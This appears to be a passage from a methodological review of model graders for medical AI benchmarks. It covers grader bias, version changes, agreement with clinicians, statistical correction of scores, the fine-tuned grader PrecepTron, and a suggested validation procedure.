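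A weak grader can also make good and bad models look more alike, since its mistakes take points from strong answers and give undeserved points to weak ones. In an extreme example, Pombal and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B, relative to its usual strictness, overrated its own HealthBench replies by 10.9 points and underrated GPT-5's by 12.5. This narrowed the gap between the two models by more than 23 points, though self-preference explains part of that. In the German study, Gemma 3 4B's kappa with the physicians' consensus was only 0.33, compared with 0.69 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.71 for a typical physician.

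A larger or newer grader isn't always better. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen3 graders with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion brought a reliable gain. Successive versions of the MiniMax model brought no reliable gain.

A new version of a model can also use the scoring scale differently. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2, and the new grader gave a single score to 93% of the proposals. Other proposals replaced 59% of those in the top 30%. Anyone who saw only the new ranking might have thought the proposals had changed, though they and the instructions were the same.

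Scores on medical benchmarks also depend on the grader. Shortening MDIA's replies raised its HealthBench Professional score when GPT-5.4 was the grader but lowered it when Gemini 2.5 Pro was.

When a grader runs on a company's servers, researchers may not control when it changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, notes that some model names are aliases that a provider can point to a different version. The researchers therefore had every grader score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study. One provider withdrew its model partway through, and all 12 requests failed. Providers can also block medical material. OpenAI's content filter rejected every request when Afrasyab tried to use GPT-5.5 to grade the original HealthBench replies, so he had to use GPT-4.1 mini.

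Researchers can detect an unannounced change in a grader by having it regrade a fixed set of answers at regular intervals, as the essay study did. If the grader becomes unavailable, researchers who saved every model's answers can have a replacement regrade them. An open-weight grader avoids both problems because researchers can keep a copy and run it themselves.

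## Checking and correcting a model grader against clinicians

To find out how much a model grader's errors matter, researchers have clinicians grade some of the same answers and measure the agreement. Many papers report agreement as a single number, which can be high even if the grader is poor at the judgments that matter most, because agreement depends on the task, the criterion and how the researchers combine the clinicians' verdicts.

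### Why one agreement figure isn't enough

In Li and colleagues' review of 134 healthcare studies, 13 studies reported percent agreement between model graders and experts, ranging from 66% to 96%. Ten reported kappas from 0.59 to 0.88, and 13 reported correlations from 0.40 to 0.94. Most of the studies reported none of these measures, and researchers whose grader did badly may have been less likely to report its agreement with experts.

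A model can agree well with human annotators on one task and poorly on a similar one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. The second task is probably closer to grading, where a wrong answer often differs from a right one in a single detail.

Two graders' rankings can also correlate highly even when they disagree about the best models. CMB-Clin, the free-text part of the Chinese benchmark CMB, has 74 textbook cases with 208 questions. In 2023, Wang and colleagues had three annotators with medical training score 320 answers from 11 models. GPT-4 scored the same answers using the same guidelines and reference solutions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, but the annotators put ChatGPT first and GPT-4 second, and GPT-4 reversed that order.

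The swap is weak evidence of self-preference, because the experts' averages for the two models were 4.53 and 4.52 out of 5. When the team ran GPT-4's scoring three more times, GPT-4 and ChatGPT tied at 4.51. The larger problem is that the experts' averages for the 11 models ranged from 2.26 to 4.53. Almost any grader can tell the best of these models from the worst, so a correlation of 0.93 doesn't show that GPT-4 can separate two good ones. (The paper describes the swap as the only difference between the rankings, but a single swap of neighbours would leave a correlation of 0.99, so there must have been others.)

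Measured agreement also depends on whether the grader has to match one expert or most of them. Li and colleagues cite a grader of medical summaries that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. The first measure is very generous because when experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer matches at least one of them. The grader can't be marked wrong on these cases, which are the hardest to judge.

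On HealthBench, the usual evidence for the grader is that it agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, checked this on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.707 with physicians, and physicians had 0.681 with each other. If the graders are equally strict, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.41 and 0.36. GPT-4.1 is therefore about as reliable as one physician on these criteria, but one physician isn't very reliable. (DeLucia and colleagues quote an F1 of 0.79 for the same grader, possibly for one verdict rather than the average of both.)

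A grader's overall agreement with clinicians can also hide poor agreement on one criterion. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, tested model graders on 576 pairs of answers to cases that clinicians had written to make models fail. The best grader, Gemma-4-31B, had kappas of 0.57 to 0.61 with clinicians on four criteria, including clinical soundness and completeness, but only 0.31 on safety. The clinicians agreed with each other on safety no better than the grader agreed with them, so a better grader may not help much until the criterion is clearer. The grader also rated most pairs equally safe, and kappa tends to be lower when most verdicts are the same.

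These results probably overstate how well the graders would do on ordinary pairs. The researchers kept only pairs on which all the clinicians had the same overall preference, which removed the most debatable ones.

A model grader can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. When the graders tested by DeLucia and colleagues agreed with clinicians that an answer was incomplete, the graders' reasons seldom fully matched the clinicians', and in 30.2% of cases they were entirely different. Two clinicians might also name different omissions, so these figures would be easier to interpret alongside the same figures for pairs of clinicians.

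The graders were also no use for deciding which answers clinicians should read. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all the answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

Letting graders abstain doesn't solve this problem, since most model graders in the German flashcard study almost never did. The two smallest graders that Philipp and colleagues tested abstained on 4.2% and 6.4% of answers, but not consistently more often on harder questions. When a grader never abstains, its verdicts on difficult answers look as certain as the rest, so researchers don't get the warning that a physician's abstention would give them.

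### Correcting a score for grading errors

Suppose a grader passes 95% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. Model A gives good answers 80% of the time and model B 90% of the time. The grader passes this share of model A's answers:

$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.40 = 84\%.$$

The same calculation gives 89.5% for model B. The ranking is right, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 5.5. Model A gives twice as many bad answers as model B, but judging by the scores, it gives only about one and a half times as many. Detecting a difference between the models with the same confidence also takes about three times as many answers as it would with a perfect grader.

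If researchers know the grader's error rates, they can reverse the calculation. Let $q$ be the share of answers the grader passes, $a$ the share of good answers it passes, and $b$ the share of bad answers it passes. The true share of good answers is

$$p = \frac{q - b}{a - b}.$$

For model A, this gives (0.84 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 0.80. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

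Agnoli and colleagues made this kind of correction in their study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. They used a small model to check whether the pages cited for a health statement supported it. The model judged 47.1% of the statements supported. On a sample of 100 statements, human coders judged 67 supported and the model only 54. The model had passed 51 of the 67 supported statements (76%) and 3 of the 33 unsupported ones (9%). The formula therefore gives

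$$\frac{0.471 - 0.091}{0.761 - 0.091} \approx 56.7\%,$$

which is the corrected figure in the paper. Its 95% interval runs from 45.3% to 68.6%. It is so wide mainly because the error rates come from only 100 statements.

The correction works only if the human labels are right and the grader passes good answers much more often than bad ones. The formula divides by the difference between those two pass rates, so a small difference magnifies every error in the estimates. If clinicians disagree about what counts as a good answer, the formula only estimates how that panel would have graded the answers.

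The grader's error rates on each benchmarked model's answers must also match those on the checked sample, and self-preference breaks this condition. Suppose the grader comes from the same family as model A and passes 70% of model A's bad answers instead of the usual 40%. Model A scores 90%, just ahead of model B's 89.5%. With the usual error rates, the formula adjusts model A's score to 91% and model B's to 90%, so the worse model still comes first. Researchers therefore need separate error rates for each model, or at least each model family.

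The checked sample must also contain enough bad answers. A random sample of 100 answers from model B has only about ten, so if the grader passes 40% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 30 points. Even with good estimates, the formula corrects only the average and leaves individual verdicts unchanged. It also applies to pass-or-fail verdicts, so a rubric with many criteria needs a separate correction for each criterion or group of similar criteria.

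### PrecepTron

Buckley and colleagues tried to improve model graders' verdicts. In September 2026, they released PrecepTron, a grader they made by training the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on scores from GRAND-ROUNDS, their dataset of 9,217 physician scores.

They first gave general models the published rubrics without any training. The table shows how often each grader agreed with physicians on five tasks. On the two diagnosis tasks, which are scored from 0 to 5, a grader agrees if its score is within one point of the physicians' score. On the other three, the scores can differ by up to 10% of the maximum.

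| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B, untrained | PrecepTron | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, difficult published cases | 74% | 83% | 87% | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 28% | 68% | 30% | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Management decisions | 84% | 80% | 71% | 72% | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 76% | 81% | 77% |
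| Diagnosis, emergency department | 91% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

None of the three leading models matched the physicians on every task, and the models often disagreed with each other. On diagnostic reasoning, GPT-5 agreed with physicians less than half as often as Gemini did. GPT-5's strictness could explain much of this gap, since it gave these answers 59% of the points on average and the physicians gave 74%. A grader that was 15 points too strict on every answer would never come within 10% of the physicians' scores, even if it ranked all the answers correctly. Adding a constant to GPT-5's scores might therefore have closed much of the gap, but the paper doesn't report trying this.

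To make PrecepTron, Buckley and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. They trained one set for each rubric, using 20% of the cases, or two cases if a task had fewer than ten, which came to between 2 and 46 cases per task. Low scores were rare, so they repeated low-scoring examples in the training data to keep the model from always choosing the most common score. Without this step, agreement on consultation notes hardly changed, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

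Training raised agreement by 4 to 15 percentage points. The largest gain, on diagnostic reasoning, came from just 93 scored answers to two cases. PrecepTron was the outright leader on only one of the five tasks, but it did fairly well on all of them. It runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor, so a hospital can use it without sending patient data to another company.

The results were less encouraging for the emergency cases, where agreement rose from 87% to 91% after training but kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60. The three leading models had kappas between 0.72 and 0.77. Percent agreement alone would have suggested that the training had helped.

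The claim that PrecepTron reaches physician-level agreement also needs some caution. Where several physicians had graded an answer, the researchers compared the grader with their final or average score, but compared physicians with each other one at a time. A final or average score is easier to match than a single physician's, as the physicians' own results in the German study showed. The test included only four diagnostic reasoning cases and three management cases. Each had many answers, but these don't show how well the grader would handle a new case.

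Putting the same physician scores in the grader's prompt worked less well than training it on them. Adding five scored examples to the prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's agreement with physicians on consultation notes from 76% to 67%, although it helped on some other tasks. GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the version whose scores best match physicians' scores, lowered agreement on management decisions from 72% to 63%. Buckley and colleagues tried these methods only on Qwen3-32B, so a stronger model might make better use of examples. But when DeLucia and colleagues gave graders worked examples, the graders became stricter without getting better at telling good responses from bad ones.

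PrecepTron then rescored the answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases used for training, and reproduced their main findings:

- GPT-4 was often right on difficult published cases (2023).
- A chatbot, attending physicians and residents came out in the same order on the quality of their consultation notes (2024).
- GPT-4 did as well as or better than physicians with conventional resources in two trials, one on diagnosis (2024) and one on management (2025).
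- In an emergency department study, diagnoses became more accurate between triage and admission, and OpenAI's o1 did about as well as internists (2026).

This is useful evidence that PrecepTron can stand in for the original physicians when researchers want to add a new model to an old comparison. But PrecepTron learned from those physicians' scores and, as Buckley and colleagues acknowledge, inherited their preferences, so its scores don't independently confirm the findings. A version trained on specialists' scores could show whether the conclusions depend on who grades.

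### Solving a case from its first 40 words

With a model grader, Buckley and colleagues could run an experiment that would have taken physicians far too long to grade. They showed GPT-5 the first 10 tokens (word fragments) of a case, then the first 20, and so on, and had PrecepTron score each answer. They used 50 NEJM cases published after GPT-5's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

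Given 50 or fewer tokens (about 40 words), compared with about 1,600 in a typical case, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in its list of ten for 42% of the cases. The right diagnosis was in its top three for 14% and was its first choice for 12%. Most of the 42% therefore comes from the lenient scoring, which accepts the right diagnosis anywhere in the list.

The choice of cases also matters. One case begins "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this", and from those words alone GPT-5 ranked anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis first. The diagnosis, a rare inflammation of the brain sometimes caused by an ovarian tumour, was correct, although nothing in those words suggests a brain disease. GPT-5 probably guessed from the kinds of illness in young women that a journal of unusual cases would publish, which would be a poor way to diagnose a 19-year-old in an ordinary hospital.

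Some of the credit was also undeserved. In the case of a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart, PrecepTron gave GPT-5 full marks for listing three rhythm and thyroid problems. The actual diagnosis was a hole between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. This looks like a plain error, though the paper calls it a borderline judgment. The grader may have learned this leniency from the physicians.

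The other two tasks, diagnostic reasoning and management, had different problems. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points on all four diagnostic reasoning cases within 50 tokens, but in three of the four published examples the correct diagnosis wasn't among its three suggestions. The rubric gives many points for presenting evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, even if none of them is right. In the management task, the questions contained much of the case information. One asked whether to drain fluid from the abdomen and chest, so GPT-5 needed only the text "alcoholic cirrh" to write a good answer.

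The experiment shows that a high score on these tests isn't good evidence that a model can read a long case and revise its answer in light of new facts. Benchmark developers could also report the score when a model sees only the first 50 tokens of each case, just as researchers test image questions without the image. The difference between that and the full score would show how much a model gains from the rest of the case.

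### Comparing the remedies

Li and colleagues know of no large controlled study that compares ways to improve a medical model grader on the same task, so the evidence for each method comes from different tasks and graders. Of the 134 studies they reviewed, 132 relied on prompt design, 18 combined several judgments, 10 fine-tuned the grader and 6 let it look up outside information.

Reference answers are a sensible first step if the question has a stable answer, because they supply facts that the grader may lack. GPT-4o's grades on skin questions matched experts' grades much better when it had a reference answer. But a grader with a reference may reject good answers that differ from it.

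Panels of model graders have done little to improve agreement in direct tests. Philipp and colleagues tried panels of three, five and seven models, and the best five-model panel beat Gemini 3 Flash alone by 0.001 in kappa. They chose that panel on the same data they used to test it, which should have favoured it. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found a kappa of 0.564 for a three-model vote, compared with 0.583 for its best member. Buckley and colleagues found 44% agreement on diagnostic reasoning when they averaged GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, compared with 68% for Gemini alone.

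Averaging graders' scores can't remove errors the graders share, and it mixes a good grader's scores with worse ones. A panel still helps against self-preference, and it can reveal when a result depends on the grader. In a comparison by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, the same medical model won 41% of the time with one grader and 29% with another.

Fine-tuning is the best-supported way to make a model grader match a particular group of physicians, especially if the main problem is the grader's strictness. It requires scored examples and some technical skill, has to be repeated for a new rubric, and also teaches the grader the physicians' mistakes.

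Of the four, only a human audit can reveal errors nobody expected. When a clinician checked 60 items from an early version of the MeditronFO training data, ten were bad enough to reject. Two model graders found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations.

Audits can also correct a model's score without assuming that the grader makes the same errors on every model. Clinicians recheck a random sample of the answers the grader passed and another of those it failed. In the earlier example, they would find that about 90.5% of model A's passed answers and 25% of its failed answers were good. The corrected score is 0.84 × 0.905 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 80%. This requires a separate audit for every model.

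### A validation procedure

Buckley and colleagues published a five-step protocol for testing a grader on a new task. With additions based on the other studies, a reasonable order is:

1. Fix the rubric, and decide in advance how much agreement is enough for each criterion. Safety criteria need their own threshold.
2. Collect answers of varied quality from weak models, strong models and people. The protocol suggests starting with 50 to 100 scored answers from a handful of cases. A precise error rate takes more, since even 100 bad answers leave a margin of about 10 points.
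3. Have at least two clinicians grade each answer independently. Let them abstain, and keep every verdict and reason.
4. Divide the material into training and test sets by case. If answers to the same case appear in both, the test will make the grader look better than it is.
5. Try several graders that meet the hospital's privacy rules. Good results on somebody else's task are no substitute for this test.
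6. Compare each grader's verdicts with the clinicians' on the test cases, separately for each criterion and each tested model. Count how many good and bad answers it passes, and report kappa as well as percent agreement. Compare individual clinicians with the same consensus, leaving out their own votes.
7. Check whether the grader favours long answers, answers in a certain position or answers from its own model family. Read some of its explanations to see whether it noticed the same problems as the clinicians.
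8. If agreement is too low, add reference answers, adjust for strictness or fine-tune the grader. Then test it again on new cases, because the first test set has already influenced the choice.
9. Run the benchmark and have clinicians audit a random sample of passed and failed answers from each model. Send them every answer on which graders disagree about safety, and keep these extra answers separate when calculating the correction.
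10. Publish the grader's exact version, prompt and training data, along with the clinicians' verdicts and both the raw and corrected scores. Repeat the check when the grader, the rubric or the relevant medical guidelines change.
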